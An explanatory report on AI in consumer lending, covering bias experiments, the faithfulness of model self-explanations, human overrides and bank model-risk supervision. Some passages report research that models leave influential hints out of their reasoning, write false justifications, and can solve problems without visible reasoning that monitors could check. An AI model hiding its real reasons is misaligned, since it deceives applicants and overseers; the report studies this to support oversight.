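In this study the models favoured white applicants, whereas in the tests by Arcuschin and colleagues they favoured minority applicants. It isn't clear why the results differ, because the studies used different models, prompts and applications, and only one let the models reason in writing. A lender could not safely infer from either study which group its own system would favour.

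Adding an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap in the mortgage experiment and cut the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. This is encouraging for lenders that want to reduce discrimination, but it also means that some applicants' results depended on a sentence in the lender's prompt. An explanation that lists only facts about the applicant would leave that out.

### Incomplete reasons and false ones

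In tests unrelated to lending, models also leave out of their explanations things that influenced their answers. In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

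Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. A short text can't record everything in a calculation spread across a large network. They asked small models the same questions repeatedly to see whether the models would eventually mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The chance stayed below 50% for the other two models, and repetition made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

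Their distinction matters for research on how models work, but it gives a lender little protection. A lender can't leave out a principal reason under Regulation B, so an incomplete list can break the rule even if everything on it is true. Nora also receives only one letter rather than sixteen.

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They showed other language models one of a model's decisions and asked them to predict its decision on a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. They then measured the share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrected:

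(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% eliminates 30% of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the errors. The pairs came from tasks such as predicting income or heart disease, and none involved loan approval. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. This counts against the argument in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that a model's explanation is unlikely to describe how it made its prediction, because the model has no access to that information.

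However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the second case wrong. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

These results are compatible with the loan experiments. An explanation that cites debt and income may predict most of a model's decisions and still omit a religious affiliation that changes a few of them. Lenders could therefore use self-explanations to get a rough idea of how a model treats applicants, but these explanations are a poor basis for telling an individual applicant why she was refused.

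Newer models may need written reasoning less. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, concluded that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Judging Nora's file is probably much easier than solving such a problem. A model that can decide without writing anything may still write down its real reasons, but the lender can no longer assume that the decision depended on the text.

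The lender may not see the model's full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default. If a letter explaining a loan decision were based on a summary, the lender could not check the letter against the full reasoning.

### Looking inside the model

Another approach, called mechanistic interpretability, is to study the model's internal calculations instead of what it writes. Golgoon, Filom and Kannan, then at the US card company Discover, applied it to fair lending in *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024). They prompted GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, to identify possible violations of fair lending law and looked for the parts of the network that mattered most to its answer.

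The researchers focused on attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another. They first measured how much each head pushed the model towards one answer over the other. Then they ran pairs of prompts designed to produce different answers and copied internal signals from one run into the other. If copying a head's signal changes the answer, that head contributes to it. Three heads in the last two of the model's 12 layers supported the answer, and two others worked against it.

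This shows where part of the calculation happens, but it doesn't amount to a reason for refusing a loan. GPT-2 Small was checking for legal violations, not assessing applicants, and an applicant learns nothing from hearing that the second head in layer 10 was important. To explain Nora's refusal, researchers would have to find the signals that represent her credit use and her late payment and measure how each affected this decision, all in a vastly larger model. They would also have to choose an applicant to compare her with, as with boosted trees. A lender that uses a model on a supplier's servers usually can't inspect its internal signals at all.

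Researchers have had more success in changing what a model does. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tracked information about race through the layers of models assessing mortgage applications and adjusted the models' internal signals. This reduced racial gaps by 33% on average and by up to 70%. The method can weaken the influence of a fact that researchers already suspect, but it doesn't tell an applicant which facts counted against her. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), Tatsat, of the bank Barclays, writes that mechanistic interpretability is not yet widely used in finance.

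A lender can also treat the language model as a black box and estimate Shapley values by changing its inputs. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) did this for loan applications using only four random orders of the features, which took about 440 model runs per applicant. The study then asked four small models whether each of 12 numerical features raised or lowered the chance of repayment, or had no effect. Their answers matched the measured direction for between 25% and 67% of the features, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 33% for random guessing. The questions were about features in general, so they tested how well the models described their general use of the features, not their reasons for a particular decision.

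Shapley values computed this way don't depend on the model's explanation of itself, so they are a better starting point for Nora's letter. But they require a fixed list of features. If the lender gives the model her bank statements and an email about her new job, someone has to decide which words to treat as one feature and what to replace them with, and different choices can produce different reasons.

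## What human reviewers can correct

An employee of the lender may still be able to approve Nora, whatever reasons the lender computes for refusing her. Lenders call this an override, meaning a human decision that replaces the model's recommendation in a single case. Whether overrides improve on the model's recommendations depends on which files reviewers see, what information they have that the model lacks, and what the lender rewards them for.

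### Which applications reach a person

Many lenders let software decide clear cases and send the rest to underwriters. The software company ezbob reports that, in some deployments, platforms like its own have processed more than 60% of applications without human involvement. Its clients choose where staff approve decisions, supervise them or review only exceptions.

Lenders often send human reviewers the cases closest to the cutoff, where mistakes cost little. Nora's lender earns $900 on a repaid loan and loses $6,000 on a default. On average, it loses $66 by approving someone with a 14% risk of default and $894 by approving someone with Nora's 26% risk. Suppose some refused applicants have a true risk of only 8%, because of something missing from their files. Approving one of them earns $348 on average. For the lender to break even on reversed refusals, 16% of the applicants approved must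 have this lower risk if their estimated risk was 14%, and 72% must have it if their estimated risk was 26%.

That is hard to achieve. Suppose a reviewer gets 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are mistakes. She reverses 40 of the 50, but also 95 of the 950 correct refusals. She has caught 80% of the mistakes and misjudged 10% of the other cases, yet only 30% of her reversals are right. If the model estimated a 14% risk of default for all these applicants, her reversals earn the lender about $7,700. If it estimated 26%, they lose the lender about $71,000. A lender that does this arithmetic will not have its underwriters review Nora's file, even if the model's estimate rests on an error that anyone who opened the file would notice.

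A lender can instead identify cases in which the model's prediction is uncertain, for example because equally good models give different predictions for the same applicant. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines showing the lender a yellow flag next to such predictions. The flag helps an applicant if it leads the lender to reverse an uncertain refusal. It has no effect if the lender follows the model anyway. It harms the applicant if the lender turns an uncertain approval into a refusal. If that happens more often to a protected group, the group ends up worse off than under the model alone.

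### What reviewers see, change and record

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole procedure at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. From 2021 to mid-2023, software made all of its lending decisions. The lender then brought loan officers back, partly because a 24% cap on interest rates prevented it from charging risky borrowers more, and partly because competition pushed it towards customers who were harder to judge from records.

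The model uses boosted trees, among other methods, and more than 20,000 variables. It produces a report that recommends approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company assigns each application at random to a loan officer, who spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer can change any part of the recommendation, and must write down the rationale and any new information from the meeting.

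Other lenders give their staff less freedom. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. These companies buy a score and a recommended credit line for each customer from Credit2B, a platform that computes them with a neural network. At some companies, staff had to follow the recommendation strictly. At others, they could depart from it a little, and at others they needed a senior manager's approval. The average lender had more than 7,000 borrowers, so nobody was going to read every file closely.

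Credit2B did not save the adjustments lenders made on its screen, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent. A lender without such records can't find out whose overrides work. In July 2026 the Mills Review, a report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority on AI in retail finance, argued that saying a human remains "in the loop" will not be enough. According to *The Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm CMS, firms will have to be clear about what the oversight involves, what information reviewers get and how challenges to the system are recorded.

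### Review before a decision and appeal after it

A reviewer who sees the recommendation before the lender acts on it can correct both mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals. But the applicant doesn't yet know that anything is wrong, so the reviewer has only the file unless the lender arranges a conversation, as the Zhejiang company does.

On appeal, Nora has seen the lender's reasons and can answer them, for example with proof that the late payment belonged to someone else. But appeals happen only when applicants ask for them, and nobody appeals a loan they should not have received. In Europe, the right to request human intervention is a right to this kind of appeal, and it doesn't require anyone to review the file before the refusal. The speed of an appeal can also depend on who makes it, as the Apple Card dispute showed.

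The field studies of loan staff that follow all concern review before the decision.

### Knowledge that the model lacks

A reviewer can improve on a model's decision by knowing something that is missing from the model's data. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives the examples of a recent job change and temporary financial hardship. This is true even of complex models, because no model can account for an applicant's new job without a record of it.

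Costello and colleagues tested this in November 2018 by randomly giving about half of 428 lenders a slider on the Credit2B screen. The slider started at the model's credit line, and the instructions invited lenders to move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The other lenders kept the old screen, and neither group knew it was in an experiment. The lenders had close to 500,000 business borrowers.

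After the slider appeared, the gap between recommended and actual lending grew by 18% more in the slider group than in the other group. Lenders with the slider made many small cuts and a few large increases, moving money towards customers with lower scores without lending more in total. Over the next two months, the share of their lending that fell overdue improved by 13% more than the other group's.

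The improvement came only from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model presumably had the least data. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private companies with accounts, and it made late payment worse for customers with many competing suppliers. Lenders may have accepted that risk to gain sales, since orders grew by 68% more in the slider group, but the order figures are totals for each lender and don't identify which customers placed them.

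Because the researchers assigned the slider at random, this is good evidence that people can improve on a neural network whose workings they can't see. It is weaker evidence about consumer lending. Suppliers deal with their customers all the time and hear things that aren't in any database. In one lender's notes, for example, a customer promised to pay because the supplier had been "cool enough" to allow 45 days. Nora's online lender, by contrast, has never spoken to her. The researchers also had no pre-registered plan for comparing types of borrower, and Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

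Research on judges supports the same conclusion. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a study of judges who receive algorithmic recommendations. The researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, then added details from the case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances. The model got better at predicting the more successful judges and worse at predicting the less successful ones, which suggests that the successful judges were using those details.

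Opacity makes outside knowledge harder to use well because, as Rudin pointed out, reviewers can't easily tell what a complex model has already taken into account. Suppose Nora has just started a better-paid job and her bank deposits have already risen. If the model uses those deposits, an underwriter who also weighs the new job in her favor may be counting the same money twice.

### Targets, fatigue and hometown ties

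Letting a reviewer change a decision does not help if the reviewer has reasons to make it worse. Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers at the Zhejiang company approved in 2024. The officers lent 27% more per loan than the model recommended, at an average rate of 14.5% instead of 18.2%, and for 25 months instead of 17. Their changes increased profit by an average of 0.209% of the amount lent, but reduced it on about 43% of the loans.

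Part of that small gain comes from the method. The researchers couldn't observe what would have happened on the model's loan terms, so they assumed that those terms wouldn't have changed each borrower's likelihood of default. On that assumption, lending more to someone who repays is nearly always an improvement, and loan size was the main source of the difference in profit.

The variation between loans is more informative. The researchers report each influence as a share of the standard deviation, which was 6.164 percentage points. The table converts their ranges into percentage points of the amount lent.

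| Circumstance | Change in the value the officer added |
|---|---|
| Officer's notes contain "soft" information, such as business prospects, family support or an explanation for a lawsuit | +0.2 to +0.5 |
| Officer comes from the borrower's home town, is behind colleagues on approvals, or relies on an employee in a remote area | −0.6 to −1.0 |
| Officer is working at peak hours or around a holiday, or seems to distrust the model | −0.2 to −1.5 |

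These are correlations, although random assignment makes it unlikely that some officers got easier applicants than others. The measure of distrust is debatable because Chen and colleagues counted officers as averse to the algorithm if they asked for hard information that the model had already processed. A conscientious reviewer checking for data errors would do the same. The interviews offer better evidence of distrust, since one officer said that, after more than ten years in the job, "we have better judgement than the model".

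In July 2024 the company began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, soft information added more value, and favouritism and targets did less damage, but fatigue and distrust did more damage. Chinese privacy law prevented the company from keeping records of refused applications, so the study can't show how many mistaken refusals the officers let stand, which is what matters most to someone like Nora.

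People do worse when they replace the model altogether. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams report an experiment that randomly assigned loans at a top-ten car lender to algorithmic or human underwriting. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complicated ones. The gap was also wider at thresholds where the staff's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's.

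Liu found something similar by comparing loan officers with a machine learning model on more than 30,000 small-business loans in China. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the officers used fewer pieces of hard information, combined them linearly and gave too much weight to whatever stood out.

Lenders tend to send complicated files to human reviewers, but people did worst compared with the algorithm on those files. The slider experiment suggests sending reviewers the files with missing information instead, if someone at the lender can supply it.

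### Recognising a wrong recommendation

Opacity does the most harm when a reviewer has no extra facts and must tell from the file alone that the model is wrong. An underwriter can read the scorecard's four lines and object to one, but the tree model gives her a figure of 26% and perhaps a list of computed reasons.

A reviewer may also stop checking the model's decisions carefully. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having grounds to question it, and better models can make it worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with the help of AI. Those with the better AI put in less effort. This makes sense for each recruiter, because checking seldom reveals an error, but the remaining errors are then more likely to go unnoticed.

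People don't always defer, however. *Man and machine* reports an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Chen (2019), people who saw an algorithm's recommendations about criminal defendants predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The recommendations reduced false alarms for both black and white defendants, but affected the two groups unequally when the defendants were high-risk.

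*Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) sets out three standards that Green and Chen proposed for people working with algorithms. People should predict more accurately than they would alone, judge their own performance and the algorithm's well enough to know when to rely on it, and show no bias towards particular groups. The participants met the first standard. It is a low standard for a lender that could let the model decide, because a reviewer can predict more accurately with the model than alone and still make the model's decisions worse.

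Lenders can reduce deference to the model by having reviewers make their own decision first. In the loan task in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged each application without help, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. A lender that used this order would review applications more slowly, but it would have a record of what each reviewer thought before seeing the model's answer.

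The other common proposal is to show reviewers the model's reasons. *The Power of Disagreement* describes a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information, and only some saw the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that seeing the rationale made evaluators better at choosing when to disagree with the algorithm, though they didn't disagree much more often. Mistaken refusals fell without a significant rise in bad approvals. Too much disagreement made the decisions worse, as we would expect from the arithmetic of Nora's lender.

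The most useful warning sign was what the researchers call self-contradiction, when the factors the algorithm highlights don't fit its recommendation. For example, it might refuse a loan because of heavy credit use when the applicant had barely used her cards. Freiesleben and colleagues showed that such a contradiction doesn't prove the decision was wrong. Overrides can still help if reviewers are right often enough, as the evaluators were in this experiment.

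An explanation can also seem to contradict an applicant's file when it doesn't. A reviewer who saw file age listed as a reason against the applicant with the 24-year-old account in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation might think it was a mistake and approve her. But the reason matched the model, and her file showed a serious missed payment.

Explanations seem to help reviewers only when combined with other information. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, a related field experiment on very small loans, evaluators given only a large amount of information or only the machine's explanations did not improve on the machine's decisions. Evaluators given both cut the default rate significantly below the machine's own, and the differences between men and women shrank. The researchers attribute this to active rethinking prompted by the combination. An underwriter who sees four computed reasons but no file is in the same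 position as the evaluators who had only the explanations.

This seems to conflict with the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, in which Belton and colleagues found that people who saw more of an algorithm's logic were worse at noticing its flaws. But the participants were members of the public judging short, invented cases. The result is a reason to be wary of explanations when people have little else to check them against. It doesn't show how trained staff with a full file would behave.

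Reviewers may also avoid learning that an AI discriminates. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. They were members of an online research panel, not loan officers, according to the *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* registration. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most profit. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when the researchers hid the borrowers' demographics or presented the explanations as purely financial. This suggests they did not want to learn about discrimination that would have cost them money to correct.

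### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems, including most credit-scoring AI, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in a particular case, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article applies to credit assessment until December 2027.

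These duties concern what the overseer is able to do. Article 14 does not require a person to look at each refusal, and a lender could comply even if its reviewer had full power to override decisions but never did so. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest remedy for the problems in the field studies. Article 14 does not deal with workloads or pay, yet the loan officers in Zhejiang did worse when tired or behind on their targets, and the online participants avoided explanations because of a bonus.

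Under the GDPR, whether a decision counts as automated depends on human involvement. EU data protection authorities said in guidelines from 2018 that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An underwriter who sees only a score and an "approve" button does not meet that standard.

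The safeguards for automated decisions do not apply when a person is genuinely involved, so a lender can benefit from adding a reviewer who changes nothing if it can pass the review off as genuine. The UK's test of "meaningful human involvement" has the same problem. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the test in March 2026, titled *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Two months later, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) noted evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the regulator's position on recruitment is that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. If the same reasoning applies to loans, a right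 to appeal an automated refusal does not make it a human decision.

How often reviewers disagree with the model is hard to interpret, because a reviewer who nearly always agrees may be accepting whatever the screen shows or may be working with a good model. Lu said that in that experiment, too, following the algorithm was the sensible choice in most cases. A lender could learn more by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch, and by tracking the loans they approved against the model's advice. It would also have to let reviewers approve a random sample of clear refusals to learn anything about applicants like Nora, whose files no reviewer opens.

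## How banks and supervisors keep control of lending models

An underwriter who overrides a model changes only one of its thousands of decisions, so someone with authority over the model has to notice when it goes wrong and restrict it, replace it or switch it off. Banks call their procedures for doing this "model risk management". Supervisors publish guidance on it and send examiners to check how well banks do it.

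The main US text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

### From the inventory to the off switch

Suppose Nora's lender is a large bank that wants to replace its scorecard with boosted trees. It first enters the new model in its inventory, a list of every model in use or under development, with enough information to judge the risks of each. The bank can keep this list without understanding the trees. The list matters because one model may use another's output. Nora's 26% may depend on a credit bureau's score and on a second model's estimate of her income, and an error in either would carry through to the 26%.

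Next, people who did not build the model test it. SR 26-2 uses the term "effective challenge" and describes testers who have the expertise to criticise a model, the independence to be objective and the standing to get it changed. They can do much of this work without reading the model's trees. If the model gave 1,000 borrowers an average default risk of 6%, about 60 should default. Chance alone would rarely move that number by more than 15, as long as one borrower's default doesn't make another's more likely. If 85 default, the model's risk estimates are too low. The testers can also run the old scorecard on the same applications and look at the applicants for whom the two models give different results.

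FinRegLab warns against testing a model in isolation from the decision rules that use its scores. In its example, a lender approves everyone with a score of 700 or more, refuses everyone below 600 and sends the rest for further analysis. If the model scores people 20 points too low, someone who should have scored 650 still goes to further analysis, but someone who should have scored 610 is automatically refused.

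Testers should also judge whether the model's design makes sense, which the guidance calls conceptual soundness. On Nora's scorecard, they can ask why one late payment lowers the score by 35 points and challenge the answer, but nobody chose the equivalent numbers in the trees. Where a review of the theory is impractical, the guidance lets testers use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. A bank can therefore validate a model that nobody there understands, but this check is weaker because computed explanations depend on choices made outside the model, such as the comparison group.

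A committee or senior manager approves the model, normally after validation and often with conditions. A bank with an urgent business need may start using the model before validation is finished, in which case SR 26-2 suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

A bank can limit a model to the uses its testers examined. It might use the model only for personal loans below $10,000, or send an underwriter any applicant whose credit score is lower than every score in the training data. Software can enforce such limits on any model, but they cover only the risks someone anticipated. An applicant can be within the permitted range on every feature and still have a combination of values that no past borrower had. A model that relies on combinations of features may then give her an almost arbitrary estimate.

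After launch, the bank monitors the model. Defaults are the best evidence but take months or years to arrive, so analysts also watch for changes in applicants' scores. A common measure is the population stability index:

Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

The sum runs over bands of scores, where *e* is a band's share of applicants when the bank tested the model and *a* is its share now. Suppose the safest band shrinks from 50% of applicants to 40%, the middle band stays at 30% and the riskiest grows from 20% to 30%. The index is then about 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, analysts start to investigate at 0.1 and treat 0.25 as a major shift, so the share of applicants in the riskiest band could grow by half without prompting an investigation.

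Monitoring can show that a model's estimates have drifted without showing why. With a scorecard, an analyst can look for the line whose points no longer fit. With a model built from many decision trees, she may not be able to find the cause, so she has less information for deciding whether to move the cutoff, retrain the model on newer loans or stop using it.

The bank can stop using a model only if it has another way to make decisions. It may keep the old scorecard in working order or hand the files to underwriters, though a team sized for borderline cases can't read every application. Based on figures from Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, replacing boosted trees with a five-feature model would also cost Nora's lender about $70 per application, or roughly $700,000 a month at 10,000 applications. A manager can withdraw a model without understanding it, but with that much money at stake she will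 want to know how serious the fault is, which is harder to find out when she can't read the model.

None of these steps is likely to catch a mistaken refusal. Outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened, covers only people who received a loan. SR 26-2 also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A default costs a lender far more than turning away a good customer, so a bank that manages its own financial risk well will spend most of its effort on mistaken approvals.

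### Guidance that banks may ignore

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that had applied since 2011. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. Under a footnote, examiners can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. On the day SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the agency's 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models. The year before, the OCC had told small banks that they did not have to validate their models annually.

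The guidance clearly covers boosted trees, but not a rule that refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, because no statistical theory underlies such a rule. It also excludes generative AI, including the language models described earlier, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a language model to assess applications therefore has to work out suitable controls from its general practices. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, criticises this.

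Banks had lobbied for a revision. The American Bankers Association wanted examiners to focus on a model's inputs, outputs and outcomes rather than details such as a language model's code, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers policy recommendations for proposed AI 'action plan'* (2025). This approach is sensible for tests that work on any model, but it would give an examiner little help with a model whose results had worsened for no obvious reason.

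The guidance also does not apply to nonbank lenders, which include many online lenders. Some of these lenders answer to state supervisors, whose national association published its own AI framework for examiners in September 2026.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

In an October 2026 survey sponsored by SAS and Microsoft, 76% of banking leaders expected AI to make autonomous decisions, though not necessarily about loans.

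On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess AI systems. The agency's notice, *Super Intelligence* (2026), takes its title from the Trump administration's new term for AI. The term covers systems of any capability, including ordinary chatbots. The OCC wrote the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

In its framework, the OCC (2026) tells examiners that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. Technical sophistication matters less, since a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Michael Hsu, an earlier head of the agency, made a similar argument in 2024. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports that he said the risks of weak controls rise steeply as AI goes from supplying information to assisting staff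 and then to acting by itself, and that banks should establish who is accountable before each step.

The framework sorts uses of AI into four tiers. This list is shortened from Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

| Tier | Typical system | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts at least partly by itself, with a large impact that is hard to reverse | Real-time credit decisions, autonomous payments |
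| 2: High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision, while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve | Summaries of documents for credit memos |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action and has no access to customer or financial data | General questions from employees |

A language model that refused Nora within seconds would belong in the top tier. One that only advised an underwriter would probably belong in the second. One that summarised her payslip for the underwriter might belong in the third, but if the underwriter trusted the summary, an error about her income could decide the case just as surely.

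The table is a less reliable guide to boosted trees, the most common kind of complex lending model. In a footnote, the OCC explains that the April guidance applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic models. Boosted trees are neither, so they remain mainly under the April guidance, which has no tiers.

Because a human reviewer can move a system to a lower tier, banks have a reason to add one who does nothing, as they do under European data protection law. The OCC anticipated this by requiring reviewers to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or halt what the system does, according to the National Law Review. The framework's term for a review that falls short is "a nominal click", according to Crowell & Moring, who suggest that banks keep records of approvals and interventions.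 Those records would show how often reviewers stepped in, but the field experiments on loan staff suggest that frequent intervention can make decisions worse.

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists explainability as one of seven factors in the tiering, along with the consequences of a decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, and provenance. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), examiners would ask whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal duties such as adverse action notices. This test is demanding, but failing it can only contribute to a higher tier and stricter controls, because explainability is one factor among seven. Under Regulation B, a lender that can't give accurate reasons for an adverse action breaks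 the law, however well it scores on the other six factors.

The framework also adapts the usual controls to systems whose behavior can change from day to day. A single round of validation is weak evidence of how a language model will behave later, because the model may answer the same prompt differently and its supplier may update it. An agent can also do harm while running without technical faults. The suggested safeguards include limits on how much an agent can do in a given time, narrow permissions, fallback procedures and a way to suspend it.

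None of this binds banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. An examiner who finds a serious weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to address. Under standards that took effect on 2 November, the examiner must identify an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. A possible future violation is not enough by itself.

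A bank that sends out letters with false reasons breaks the law, so under that threshold an examiner can act once someone proves the reasons were false. But if the bank's opaque model refuses many people who would have repaid, there may be neither a violation nor a material risk to the bank, and the examiner would have little to base a finding on.

### Better Markets and the missing explanation

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework later in November. *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports its objections, but is based on the group's own material and includes no response from the OCC. The group argued that the framework ignores the risk that a model will refuse creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and leaves banks to work out how AI affects fair lending.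 Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, asked how a bank that can't explain a refusal can claim its processes are credible.

The framework partly addresses LeFlore's criticism, because it counts explainability as a risk factor, mentions refusal notices, and tells examiners that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. LeFlore makes a stronger point about creditworthy people whom a model refuses, because a bank can send them accurate reasons for the refusal and still have misjudged them.

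Phillip Basil, a colleague of LeFlore's, also complained that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) helps explain the second complaint. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category or require a bank to set a separate limit on how much AI risk it will accept, yet the governance section says the board "may" set one. Those statements are compatible, but they give an examiner little to insist on. The same section says that the board and senior managers may name accountable executives and receive reports on important uses of AI, which is weaker than the principle Basil wanted.

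Better Markets had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models, in a broader report the week before. American lenders already have to give reasons for a refusal or offer to provide them, so the audits would add more than the explanations, particularly if auditors could examine refused applications as well as approved loans.

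### How far supervisors elsewhere insist on understanding

In *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues pointed out that guidance on model risk often assumes that someone can explain the model, but the available explanation methods can be unstable or misleading. They suggested that supervisors could still allow complex models, accepting less explainability in exchange for better performance, as long as banks assess the risks and add safeguards. They suggested tighter restrictions for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, such as allowing complex models only for certain kinds of lending.

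The American guidance, SR 26-2, takes a similar position but sets no penalty for doing without the safeguards. Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its own model risk principles to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. These banks must give a named senior manager overall responsibility for model risk. Like the OCC's tiers, the principles treat poor explainability as a reason to consider a model riskier, not to ban it.

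The European Union formally asks for more understanding. Under the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination, a bank should understand the methodology, assumptions and limitations of any automated model it uses to decide on credit, but the guidelines don't define how much understanding is enough. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require lenders to monitor high-risk systems and suspend any they have reason to think present a serious risk.

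### What a bank gives up when it buys a model

These controls are harder to apply when the model comes from another company, which may treat the code, the training data and the method as trade secrets. SR 26-2 acknowledges this but says that the same principles apply. The bank should learn what it can about the design and the development data, have its own staff or outsiders validate the model, and keep comparing its predictions with results. The bank can test whether the model works on its own customers but may have to rely on the supplier's account of how it works. It must still give accurate reasons when it refuses an applicant, even if the supplier's software computed them.

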